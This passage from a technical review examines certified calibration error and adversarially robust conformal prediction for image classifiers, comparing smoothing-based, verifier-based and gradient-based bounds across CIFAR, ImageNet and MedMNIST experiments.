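The rule for choosing networks also favours the fine-tuned ones. There were 112 candidate networks for each fine-tuning method, while only two of the 22 original SmoothAdv networks passed the accuracy cut at radius 0.5 and only four at radius 1.0. This advantage does not affect comparisons between the control and either version of ACT, because all three had the same number of candidates. Emde and colleagues apparently used the same test images to choose the networks and to report results. Random error is probably minor, because at least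 3,500 images had certified labels at every radius, which keeps the standard error of an average gap below one point.

The position of the accuracy cut matters more. At radius 0.5, an original SmoothAdv network with 55.2% certified accuracy falls just below the cut. Its ACCE equals Brier-ACT's best, so a cut one point lower would have reduced the baseline's ACCE from 49.3% to 41.3%. At radius 1.0, the cut excludes a network with 34.3% certified accuracy and an ACCE of 52.8%. Including it would remove most of the apparent advantage of Brier-ACT and plain fine-tuning but leave ACCE-ACT 5.7 points ahead, although a lower cut might help the fine-tuned networks too. The excluded network at radius 1.0 was also one of the seven starting points, so fine-tuning only had to raise its accuracy by about 0.7 points for it to enter the comparison.

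Comparing each network with its own starting point avoids the cut. The most accurate of the original networks at radius 0.5 had 57.6% certified accuracy and an ACCE of 49.7%. Fine-tuning it with ACT raised its certified accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered its ACCE by 7.5 points. The original networks with an ACCE that low had certified accuracies of only 55% to 56%, so fine-tuning gained about three or four points of accuracy at the same ACCE. Emde and colleagues also plot the results separately for each starting network and report that ACCE-ACT did better than plain fine-tuning on all of them.

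### Other datasets

For FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN and CIFAR-100, Emde and colleagues trained their own SmoothAdv baselines and certified 500 test images. For ImageNet, they started from four published networks and tried six settings for each. The table gives the lowest ACCE, in percent, chosen as before.

| Dataset | Radius | Certified accuracy | SmoothAdv | Brier-ACT | ACCE-ACT |
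|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.5 | 76–79 | 42.55 | 42.35 | 39.62 |
| FashionMNIST | 1.0 | 60–63 | 48.03 | 48.03 | 43.78 |
| SVHN | 0.5 | 61–64 | 41.09 | 44.37 | 39.29 |
| SVHN | 1.0 | 27–30 | 60.18 | 61.98 | 49.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 28–31 | 55.77 | 56.89 | 51.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 15–18 | 60.46 | 55.88 | 53.11 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 57–60 | 63.69 | 62.85 | 62.62 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 44–47 | 66.09 | 64.29 | 64.99 |

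ACCE-ACT has a lower ACCE than the baseline in every row, but Brier-ACT does worse than the baseline at both radii on SVHN and at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-100. None of these comparisons includes the control with plain fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the calibration attack. They are also noisier than the CIFAR-10 results. At radius 1.0 on SVHN, 27% certified accuracy is 135 correct images, and the three-point accuracy window is 15 images wide.

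On ImageNet, the improvement was only one or two points. A variant that adds a small share of the calibration error to the training loss did slightly better at most radii, with an ACCE of 61.96% at radius 0.5. Emde and colleagues note that earlier work on training for calibration either left out ImageNet or struggled to find consistent effects there. They also found a gap between calibration on training images and on test images.

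The number of noisy copies seems to matter far more than the training method. In the earlier ImageNet results, an unmodified SmoothAdv network with σ = 0.25 had an ACCE of 50.2% at radius 0.5. The baseline here, which appears to be the same network, has 63.7%. To save time, Emde and colleagues used only 10,000 noisy copies per image in this experiment, instead of 100,000. With the smaller sample, the CDF bound has to allow for 2% of all possible noisy copies scoring zero even if none in the sample do, compared with 0.6% for the larger sample. The 2σ perturbation here could raise these shares to 47% and 31%. More sampling would therefore probably lower the ACCE several times as much as ACT did.

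### Accuracy against calibration

The SmoothAdv networks for CIFAR-10 show that no single choice of training settings suits every radius. The four networks below all have σ = 0.5 and differ mainly in the size of the attacks used in training. All results are in percent.

| Training attack ε | Certified accuracy, R = 0.05 | CBS, R = 0.05 | Certified accuracy, R = 1.0 | CBS, R = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
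| 0.25 | 66.2 | 15.0 | 26.9 | 22.0 |
| 0.5 | 64.1 | 17.1 | 32.6 | 28.7 |
| 1.0 | 61.0 | 19.7 | 36.1 | 36.3 |
| 2.0 | 52.6 | 25.9 | 37.2 | 46.5 |

The most accurate network has the best CBS at radius 0.05, but the order reverses at radius 1.0, where it has the worst. Emde and colleagues found the same pattern in the rank correlations for both the ACCE and the CBS across all their original and fine-tuned networks.

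They suggest that certified accuracy at large radii depends on wide margins between the top two classes, which can also make a network overconfident. They leave the causes to future work, but the certification procedure may explain part of this. With σ = 0.5, a label can be certified at radius 1.0 only if it wins at least Φ(2), or 97.7%, of the votes. The wrong predictions that count towards the CBS at this radius are therefore those where almost all the votes go to the wrong class, usually with high confidence. Training with stronger attacks makes the votes more unanimous. More correct labels are then certified, which raises certified accuracy, but so are more wrong labels, which don't count towards certified accuracy and which the CBS penalises heavily.

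ACCE-ACT reduces this conflict but does not remove it. It reached a CBS of 24.9% with at least 35% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. Only the first SmoothAdv network in the table has a CBS that low, and its certified accuracy is 26.9%.

### Later training methods

Several later methods also aim for robust, well-calibrated networks, but they report calibration on ordinary images and do not certify it. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) trains on ordinary adversarial examples and on images perturbed to give correct predictions with as little confidence as possible. Obadinma and colleagues proposed training on their own calibration attacks, but found that significant weaknesses remained. In a later comparison on CIFAR-10, this defence had an ECE of 8.3% on unperturbed images, against 4.7% for ordinary training.

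Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, derive an upper bound on the ECE from the margin m, which here is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, at its lowest point within distance ε of the input:

ECE ≤ (K − 1) · E[exp(−m)]

The bound is stated for unperturbed inputs, but it also holds under attack, because (K − 1)·exp(−m) is at least as large as the gap between confidence and correctness everywhere in the ball. In practice it is too loose to serve as a certificate. A wrong prediction has a negative margin, so with ten classes it contributes at least 9 to the average. For any network with less than 89% accuracy, the bound is therefore above 1 and uninformative.

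The most accurate network in their CIFAR-10 experiments reached 85.5% accuracy. The bound is more useful as a guide to training. Morosini and colleagues add one penalty for predictions that change under attack and another for margins that change steeply with the input. The penalties lowered test ECE with all four optimizers (methods for updating the weights) they tried, in one case from 6.5% to 1.9%.

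*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) trains networks built so that their logit vector moves by at most L, the Lipschitz constant, per unit of input distance. A low L makes the network robust but underconfident, because its logits cannot differ enough. After each pass through the training data, LiST therefore finds the number T by which the logits should be divided to calibrate the network on held-out images, then divides L by T. An overconfident network has T above 1, so L decreases, and the process settles where T = 1.

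On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35. The network had 86.6% accuracy, an ECE of 0.8% and 34.5% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 (about 0.14). Changing an offset in the training loss raised certified accuracy to 63.1% and ECE to 1.2%, but lowered ordinary accuracy to 76.9%. These certificates are deterministic.

The constant L also limits how much confidence can change, although Chiron and colleagues do not use it that way. The difference between two logits can change by at most √2·L·R. With L = 35 and R = 0.14, this limit is about 7, which is enough to change the odds of the predicted class by a factor of 1,000. A confidence of 0.999 could then fall to 0.5, so the bound gives almost no protection for the confidences, even with good calibration on ordinary images.

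For a network with L = 1, Chiron and colleagues found that multiplying the logits by about 1.85 gave the best calibration. The difference between any two logits can then change by at most 0.37, so a confidence of 0.9 provably stays between 0.86 and 0.93, but the network is only 63% accurate.

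## Prediction sets that keep their coverage under attack, 2021–2026

A classifier can also express uncertainty by returning a set of labels instead of one label with a confidence. If a photograph might show a cat or a dog, it returns both. Conformal prediction is a standard way to choose these sets so that they contain the true label with a chosen probability, called the coverage. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one, but its guarantee fails under attack. Most methods developed since 2021 to restore the guarantee use the same smoothing bounds as certified calibration.

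### How conformal prediction works

The method needs some labelled images that the classifier did not train on. They form the calibration set, a name that has nothing to do with calibration error. Suppose there are nine of them, and the classifier gives their true labels these scores:

0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.15

For 80% coverage, the threshold is the eighth-highest score, 0.40. The set for a new image contains every label that scores at least 0.40. If the scores are 0.55 for "cat", 0.42 for "dog" and 0.03 for "fox", the set contains "cat" and "dog".

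The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the nine calibration images, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It is therefore in the top eight with probability 80%, and in that case it is at least as high as the eighth-highest calibration score. In general, for n calibration images and coverage q, the threshold is the k-th highest calibration score, where k is (n + 1)·q rounded up.

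The 80% is an average over both calibration sets and new images. With 100 calibration images and a target of 90%, the coverage of a single calibrated system typically differs from the target by about three percentage points.

An attack breaks the argument because it changes the new image but not the calibration images, so the ten places are no longer equally likely. If the new image shows a dog, lowering the score for "dog" from 0.42 to 0.39 is enough to remove that label from the set. In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) attacked CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of ℓ2 norm 0.03, and the coverage of ordinary sets fell from 90% to 87.8%. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* reports that an ordinary network's coverage approaches zero at somewhat larger radii.

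### Shifting the threshold

In 2021, Gendler and colleagues published the first method for keeping coverage under attack. As Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) describe in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, it replaces each score with its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and applies Φ⁻¹. A perturbation of size R can then change the result by at most R/σ (ε/σ in the papers), so the method loosens the threshold by that amount. If the true label passes the old threshold on the clean image, it must pass the new one on the perturbed image, so coverage stays at or above its target.

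This applies the mean bound to a threshold. If the scores in the example are averages under noise and R = σ/2, the threshold drops from 0.40 to Φ(−0.25 − 0.5) ≈ 0.23. The set is still cat and dog, but an attack can no longer remove the dog by lowering its score from 0.42 to 0.39.

The guarantee assumes exact averages, but in practice they are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. Yan and colleagues point out that the original method did not account for this. The threshold depends on every calibration image, so one bad estimate could make it wrong. With 10,000 images and 99.9% certainty about each estimate, the chance that all of them hold is about 0.005%.

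The solution is to treat the sampled average itself as the score. Conformal prediction allows random scores, as long as they are computed in the same way for the calibration images and the new image. The calibration scores then need no correction. The new image's score needs one correction for the gap between the sampled and true averages before the attack, and another for the same gap after it. With 256 noisy copies, Hoeffding's inequality gives a correction of 0.116 in each case.

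In the example, the first correction lowers the threshold from 0.40 to 0.284, the shift for the attack lowers it to 0.142, and the second correction lowers it to 0.026. "Fox", with a score of 0.03, now joins the set, which contains every label and so tells the user nothing. (The method also raises the target coverage slightly to pay for possible sampling failures, which this calculation ignores.)

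In their experiments, Yan and colleagues also got sets of all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet at 90% coverage. The radius was half the noise level in each case, 0.125 for the two CIFAR datasets and 0.25 for ImageNet. For averaged softmax scores, the formula with these settings lowers any original threshold below about 0.36 to less than zero, so every label passes.

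The method shrinks the sets by transforming the scores before averaging them. An increasing transformation does not affect ordinary conformal prediction, which uses only the order of the scores, but it does change how much the corrections enlarge the sets. The method ranks each score against 500 held-out images, from the best-fitting label to the worst, and applies a steep S-shaped curve centred on rank 0.9. Ranks of 0.89 and 0.91 become 0.02 and 0.98, so nearly every noisy copy gets a score close to 0 or 1.

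This reduced the average set to 2.3 labels on CIFAR-10 and 26.1 on CIFAR-100. A special training method lowered the CIFAR-100 average to 18.3. ImageNet also required replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, and its average set had 59.1 labels. Increasing the number of sampled copies from 256 to 4,096 on CIFAR-10 reduced the average slightly, from 2.29 labels to 1.82.

### Using the whole distribution of scores

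In 2024, Zargarbashi and colleagues replaced the mean bound with the CDF bound. Before any correction for sampling, the mean bound gave prediction sets two or three times as large as the CDF bound did at the larger radii, especially on ImageNet.

They also moved the certification to the calibration set, computing a lower bound on the true label's score for each calibration image and taking the threshold from those bounds. On ImageNet, this requires one bound per calibration image, whereas the earlier approach bounds every label's score on each new image and so needs 1,000 bounds for every image it classifies.

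This again requires all the calibration estimates to hold at once. To ensure this, the method uses the union bound, dividing the permitted failure probability among the estimates. The experiments used between 100 and 150 calibration images and 10,000 noisy copies of each.

Attackers may also tamper with the calibration set. On CIFAR-10, changing a single calibration label in the most harmful way lowered coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%. Protecting against one such change raised the average set size from 1.41 labels to 1.58. Protecting against perturbations of every calibration image required larger sets, averaging 3.17 labels at radius 0.12 and 7.32 at radius 0.25. Without the sampling correction, these averages would have been 2.47 and 4.48.

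The correction is worse with many classes because the failure probability is split among them. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* found that the CDF method returned all 1,000 ImageNet labels with 2,000 noisy copies and 90% coverage.

### Bounding the network directly

Jeary and colleagues avoid sampling by using a network verifier, a program that bounds the network's outputs layer by layer. It works much like interval propagation but gives tighter bounds. One version of their method computes upper limits on the scores of each new image, and the other computes lower limits on the calibration scores. The second version is faster at prediction time but must be recalibrated whenever the radius changes.

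The table gives coverage under attack and average set size, for a target of 90%. TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, R = 0.03 | CIFAR-100, R = 0.02 | TinyImageNet, R = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sets | 87.8%, 1.7 labels | 89.0%, 6.7 | 88.6%, 38.2 |
| Yan and colleagues | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
| The same, transformed scores | 98.3%, 8.4 | 92.5%, 26.4 | 93.1%, 90.6 |
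| Verifier, new images | 98.6%, 4.5 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 95.8%, 72.5 |
| Verifier, calibration images | 99.5%, 5.0 | 98.3%, 23.7 | 96.5%, 77.8 |

The transformed scores did badly here partly because the result depended on which images were held out. The prediction sets were reasonable in size on some random splits but contained every label on others.

The choice of noise level also put smoothing at a disadvantage in this comparison. Jeary and colleagues set the noise level to twice the radius, the same ratio that Yan and colleagues used. The mean bound depends only on that ratio, so smoothing gained nothing from the much smaller radius. More noise would have reduced this disadvantage, but their networks had not been trained on noisy images and might have classified them poorly. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, which used networks trained with noise, smoothing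 gave sets half as large as the verifier's at radius 0.02.

A verifier can handle other measures of perturbation size, such as the largest change to any pixel value, and it adds no sampling error. But it needs access to the network's internals, and it scales poorly. Bounding one image took about 0.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for the larger CIFAR-100 network, compared with 0.09 seconds for smoothing.

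### One certificate, then one noisy copy

*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) returns to smoothing and records only whether each score reaches a threshold τ. A label joins the prediction set if its score is at least τ on at least a share p of the noisy copies of the image. Calibration fixes p, for instance at 0.6, and finds the τ that gives the desired coverage on clean images.

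To protect against attacks, the method lowers p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ). With p = 0.6, R = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, a label then needs votes from only 40% of the copies. The same calculation applies to every image and label, whereas the earlier methods need a separate bound for each calibration image at least.

Votes also allow the tighter binomial limits that Cohen and colleagues used for labels. On CIFAR-10, about 150 noisy copies were enough for small prediction sets, while the CDF method needed around 2,000.

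The CDF bound improved on the mean bound by keeping more information, but discarding the size of each score helps here because a prediction set requires only a yes or no for each label. A bound on calibration error depends on how far the confidence itself can move, so this shortcut does not work there.

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reduces the number of noisy copies of each image to one. The method adds noise once to each calibration image and each new image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction with a higher coverage target. For 90% coverage at R = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the target is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) + 0.5), or 96.3%.

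The proof certifies the coverage instead of the scores. Let β be the probability, over the noise added to a new image, that the image's prediction set contains the true label. Because the set either contains the label or doesn't, an attack cannot lower β below Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − R/σ). β varies between images and only its average is known, but this bound is convex in β, so its average over images is at least its value at the average β. When R/σ = 0.5, an average of 96.3% before the attack therefore guarantees at least 90% after it.

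This guarantee is weaker than the earlier ones because coverage holds only on average over the noise, and an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it. Under the earlier guarantees, if the ordinary set for the clean image contains the true label, so does the robust set for the perturbed image, apart from sampling failures. This method's sets also vary more between runs on the same image.

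In return, the method is much faster. On ImageNet, its sets were about as large as those from the voting method with 64 to 128 copies of each image. With a diffusion model to remove the noise and a large vision transformer to classify, processing 5,000 images took 2 minutes 46 seconds with one copy each and 5 hours 55 minutes with 128.

### A cheap stand-in for the label certificate

In 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* applied a similar idea to certificates for single labels, where sampling is just as expensive. Its proxy certificate, the fast test mentioned earlier, imitates the full smoothing certificate and makes a limited share of mistakes. It works as follows:

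1. Take 200 to 500 unlabelled images and run the full certificate on each.
2. Set aside the images that pass, since no permitted attack can change their labels. Only the others can lead to a false approval.
3. Add noise once to each image and find the lowest score threshold that few enough of the uncertified images exceed.
4. For a new image, add noise once and approve the label if its score exceeds the threshold.

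The share in step 3 must be small enough to allow for attacks that raise the score. To keep false approvals below 5% at R = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, it must be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or 2.7%. With 500 images and a small correction for sample size, at most 12 uncertified images may exceed the threshold.

The paper compares the proxy with full smoothing on ImageNet, using a 50-layer residual network.

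| Radius | Certified share, smoothing | Certified share, proxy | Certified accuracy, smoothing | Certified accuracy, proxy | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.79% | 72.88% | 60.00% | 56.78% | 4.17% |
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 56.08% | 48.53% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 53.61% | 41.70% | 1.25% |
| 0.5 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 47.62% | 28.04% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | – | 41.12% | – | – |

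The proxy needs one run of the network for certification instead of 1,950. Finding the label still takes a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total falls from 2,000 runs to 51, a factor of 39.

The entry at radius 0.75 is missing because the formula permits a share of only 0.08% there, and with 500 images the correction for sample size alone is 0.2%. The method would need at least about 1,200 images. The alternative is to sample more noisy copies of each image during calibration. With 20,000 copies per calibration image, a version of the method approved 38.9% of images at this radius for a vision transformer, compared with 59.8% for full smoothing.

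A system can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects a label. At radius 0.14, this certified 72.35% of images, using an average of 829 runs per image. The 2.29-point increase over ordinary smoothing equals the proxy's rate of false approvals, so it is not a gain in robustness.

The 5% limit means that, on average, at most 5% of all images will both have a label changed by an attack and be approved by the proxy. Among approved images, the share can be higher. If the proxy approves 56% of images, up to 8.9% of the approvals could be false, and at radius 0.5, where it approves 29%, up to 17% could be. The measured rates were much lower. The limit can also fail for a rare class or an unlucky calibration set.

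This may be acceptable to someone monitoring a large stream of images, but someone who relies on one particular label gets much less from it than from an ordinary certificate, which covers that input with a failure probability of, say, 0.1%. Networks with deterministic certificates also guarantee results for individual inputs, and need only a single run, but the best one in the paper's comparison had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 0.14.

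### Coverage and calibration error

Robust coverage of 90% means that, for a new input x and every perturbation δ of size at most R,

P(the set for x + δ contains the true label) ≥ 0.9

The coverage probability is over the choice of calibration images and new input, and over the noise if the method uses it. A coverage guarantee does not imply a bound on the certified calibration error, or the reverse. A bound B on that error means that the average gap between confidence and accuracy stays at or below B however an attacker perturbs the inputs of a given labelled dataset within the radius.

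Prediction sets can keep their coverage under attack even when the classifier's confidence is poorly calibrated. The earlier classifier that gives "cat" a score of 0.55 on every CIFAR-10 image is an example. If it gives each other class 0.05, conformal prediction sets the threshold at 0.05 and returns all ten labels every time. Coverage is then 100% under any attack, but the ECE is 0.45. A less extreme example is a classifier whose labels are certified and right 90% of the time. Returning only its top label gives 90% coverage on those images under every permitted attack. Yet in the earlier example with confidences of 0.9, such an attack could raise the ECE from 0 to 0.22.

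Conversely, a classifier that is right 60% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of 0. If no attack can change its labels or its confidence, its certified calibration error is also 0. But a prediction set containing only its top label has just 60% coverage, and the reported confidence doesn't indicate which other labels to add.

Robust coverage is also one-sided, as Zargarbashi and colleagues note. It protects against an attacker removing the true label from the prediction set, but not against one adding so many wrong labels that the set becomes useless. Calibration error includes both overconfidence and underconfidence, so an attack that makes a classifier underconfident also raises it.

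A prediction set suits a user who needs to know which possibilities to keep open. A doctor who must not overlook a disease can investigate every diagnosis in the set and will miss the true one in at most 10% of cases on average, even under attack. If the user instead wants to know whether a confidence of 0.8 can be treated as roughly an 80% chance, a bound on calibration error is more suitable.

The lender from the start needs the second answer. With only two outcomes, the set for an applicant is "repay", "default", both or neither, and none of these gives the lender a probability for setting a price. Even with 90% coverage, a set containing only "repay" does not mean a 90% chance of repayment. If half of all applicants get both labels, their sets are always right, so the permitted 10% of errors can all fall on the other half, and up to 20% of the single-label sets could be wrong.

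## Bounds on calibration from local gradients, 2026

Certified calibration by smoothing takes a lot of computation and covers only the smoothed classifier. In October 2026, Fillioux and colleagues proposed *CalCErt*, a method for medical images that takes much less. It works on a trained network without smoothing or retraining, and needs only gradients, which standard software computes automatically. However, the method relies on an approximation, so its bounds are estimated rather than proven.

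### From a gradient to a bound for each bin

The gradient of the confidence gives its rate of change with respect to each pixel value, and the gradient's ℓ2 norm is the slope in the steepest direction. If this slope is L at an image x, the method assumes that no perturbation of size R can change the confidence by more than L·R.

The next step sorts a set of labelled images into confidence bins. A prediction with confidence 0.899 could easily cross from the bin 0.8 to 0.9 into the next one, so the method narrows each bin and keeps only predictions at least L·R from both edges. Here L is the largest slope among the predictions kept. For every perturbation of size up to R, the claimed bound on the gap between their accuracy and mean confidence is

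clean gap + √(ln(2/α) / (2m)) + L·R

where m is the number of predictions kept and α is 0.05. The clean gap is the bin's measured calibration error without any attack. The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and is meant to limit the change in accuracy, while the third limits the change in mean confidence.

Suppose the largest slope in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 is 0.2, and R = 0.1. No confidence should then move by more than 0.02, so the narrowed bin runs from 0.82 to 0.88. If it contains 200 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.85, and 160 of them are right, the clean gap is 0.05. Adding the Hoeffding term of 0.096 and the slope term of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.17. With 50 predictions the bound would be 0.26, and with 2,000 it would be 0.10.

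Narrowing the bin in this example removes 40% of its width. An attack can move the excluded predictions into or out of the bin, so the bound does not cover every prediction in the bin afterward. The bound also does little to limit the ECE of the whole dataset. If 40% of all predictions were excluded and each could have a gap of up to 1, the limit on the ECE would be about 0.5, even with a bound of 0.17 for the rest. A slope above 0.5 would leave nothing in the narrowed bin.

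### Experiments on medical images

Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 tasks from MedMNIST, a standard collection of medical image datasets. They used three sizes of Vision Transformer (ViT-Ti, ViT-S and ViT-B) and an 18-layer residual network. They computed the bounds on validation images and checked them on test images, with R = 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation that large could change 100 pixels by about 2.5 brightness levels each.

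The five perturbations were random Gaussian noise and four standard attacks that follow the network's gradients, either in one step (FGSM and RFGSM) or in several (BIM and PGD).

The two baselines measure each bin's calibration error on perturbed validation images and use the result directly as the bound. The first uses the same ℓ2 perturbations for every test attack, while the second uses the test attack itself.

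Coverage here is the share of bins whose calibration error on test images stays within the bound, not the coverage of prediction sets. Tightness is the average distance between the bound and the test calibration error, so lower is better. The table gives results for noise and for PGD. The last three rows are organ datasets that the researchers treat as shifted because earlier work had found differences between their training and test images.

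| Network and data | Method | Coverage, noise | Coverage, PGD | Tightness, noise | Tightness, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | Fixed baseline | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| ViT-Ti | Attack-specific baseline | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ViT-Ti | CalCErt | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| ViT-S | Fixed baseline | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| ViT-S | Attack-specific baseline | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
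| ViT-S | CalCErt | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Residual network | Fixed baseline | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Residual network | Attack-specific baseline | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Residual network | CalCErt | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Residual network, shifted | Fixed baseline | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Residual network, shifted | Attack-specific baseline | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
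| Residual network, shifted | CalCErt | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

On the eight unshifted datasets, coverage was between 0.90 and 0.99 for the Vision Transformers and between roughly 0.34 and 0.48 for the baselines. Every bound held on five of the eight datasets. When a bound failed, it failed by less than the baselines did.

The baselines are easy to beat because they don't account for sampling error. If validation and test images come from the same source, the test error should exceed the validation error about half the time. Adding a Hoeffding term to the attack-specific baseline would show how much the gradients contribute.

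The bounds are also wide. Under noise, nearly all of them held for the networks in the table, but they differed from the test error by 0.33 to 0.44 on average. With bounds this wide, a reader could not tell a well-calibrated bin from one with an error of 0.3.

Under distribution shift, coverage for the residual network fell to 0.57 with noise and 0.23 with PGD, slightly below the attack-specific baseline. The Vision Transformers did better, with coverage reaching 0.93, compared with 0.43 for the best baseline. Fillioux and colleagues warn against counting the apparently tighter bounds on the shifted data as an advantage. The sampling argument requires validation and test images from the same source, and these datasets do not meet that condition.

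Sparse bins caused another problem because their Hoeffding terms are large. With α = 0.05, the term is 0.43 for ten predictions but 0.06 for 500. The researchers replaced the separate terms with one value for all bins, which must be either too small for the sparse bins or needlessly large for the full ones. Bins with equal numbers of predictions would avoid this, but they were often so narrow that they nearly overlapped.

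High coverage against five perturbations is evidence that the bounds often hold, but it does not prove that they hold against every attack. The results suggest that the bounds fail too often under some attacks. A valid bound with α = 0.05 should hold in at least about 95% of bins, apart from sampling error in the test images. For the two transformers in the table, coverage was 98% to 99% under noise but only 90% to 91% under FGSM, RFGSM and PGD. Sampling error affects both figures, so it does not explain the difference.

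All four attacks were designed to change labels. The label-preserving attacks of Emde and colleagues would have been a more direct test.

### Why the slope at one point is not enough

A classifier with two classes and a single input x might have the sigmoid confidence function 1/(1 + e^(−100x)). At x = 0.1, the confidence is 0.99995 and the slope is 0.0045, so for R = 0.1 the method predicts a change of at most 0.0005. But the perturbation can move x to 0, where the confidence is 0.5. The true change is then about 0.5, roughly 1,000 times the prediction.

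The slope is tiny at x = 0.1 because the curve has flattened out, and it rises to 25 at x = 0. The softmax flattens the confidence curve in the same way in real networks. With two classes, the slope of a confidence p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit difference. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the method is most likely to underestimate the possible change for very confident predictions. Using the largest slope in a bin helps a little, but all the predictions in the top bin have this problem.

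Measuring the slope of the logit difference would be better. In the example, this slope is 100 everywhere, so it correctly predicts that the confidence can fall to 0.5. For a real network, the result would still be an estimate, because the logits do not change at a constant rate either. The mean bound in smoothing is not an estimate, because its limit on the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) holds at every point.

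A similar dispute arose in 2018 over CLEVER, a robustness score introduced that year in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. CLEVER measures gradients at many random points in the ball and uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the largest slope. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how even this can fail. If a network first rounds every pixel value to one of about 255 levels, its predictions hardly change, but its gradient becomes zero almost everywhere, so its CLEVER score indicates high robustness. Replacing each jump between levels with a very steep ramp makes the function continuous and has nearly the same effect.

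Goodfellow concluded, "An estimate of a bound is not a bound." The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also says that CLEVER gives no formal certificate. This objection applies more strongly to a method that measures the gradient at only one point.

Fillioux and colleagues describe their bounds as certified, but in a footnote they call the gradient norm used to compute them a first-order approximation. They warn that large slopes can make the bounds too loose to be useful. They do not discuss a slope that is too small, which is worse for a certificate because it can make the bound false.

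### Accuracy under attack

The Hoeffding term covers only sampling error, not changes an attacker can make to the sample. If an attack flips all 160 correct predictions in the worked example, accuracy drops by 0.80, more than eight times the bound of 0.096.

A proved limit on the confidence would rule this out for that bin, because the label cannot change while the confidence stays above one half.

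Bins below 0.5 have no such protection. If the scores are 0.42, 0.41 and 0.17, moving just over 0.005 from the first class to the second changes the label and leaves the confidence almost the same. An attack could therefore reduce a bin's accuracy from 0.4 to 0 while barely changing its mean confidence. A valid bound for these bins needs a separate label certificate, as in the method of Emde and colleagues.

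Fillioux and colleagues write that their certificates cover calibration but do not guarantee accuracy under attack. But any useful bound on calibration error must also limit how much accuracy can change.

### What a proved slope would cost

A proved local Lipschitz bound limits the slope at every point in the ball. Computing the smallest such bound is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large networks. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan, 2020) computes it with a mixed-integer program, but this works only for very small networks.

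Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) accept a looser limit to save time in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*. They pass bounds on the gradient through the network layer by layer, as interval propagation does for the outputs. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, this took 11 seconds and gave an average limit of about 18,600, compared with 1.7 million from multiplying the limits of the individual layers.

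Even the better figure, which limits how much the logits can change per unit of change in the pixels, is far too large to guarantee stable confidence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by one brightness level could shift a logit by up to 73, enough to reduce almost any confidence near 1 to near 0. For a six-layer network, the limit was over a million.

In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) prove bounds for the ℓ2 norm, which CalCErt also uses. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of layers. In their experiments, the proved bound approached the gradient norm at the centre as the ball shrank. A single gradient can therefore be nearly right for a small enough radius, but it cannot be used to determine whether R = 0.1 is small enough for a given network. Their method covers standard feedforward networks, but three of the four networks in the medical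 experiments are transformers.

Transformers are harder to bound because their attention layers multiply parts of the input together, so the slope can grow without limit as the input grows. The slope stays finite within a ball of inputs, and Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derive a bound on it for single attention blocks. For whole networks, *Lipschitz Thinking* reports no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

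Networks with a built-in slope limit do not need the calculation. Yudin and colleagues prove that the softmax at least halves the distance between any two logit vectors. So if the logits can move by at most 1 per unit of input distance, a perturbation of size 0.1 can change the confidence by at most 0.05. But such a network needs special training, which CalCErt was designed to avoid.

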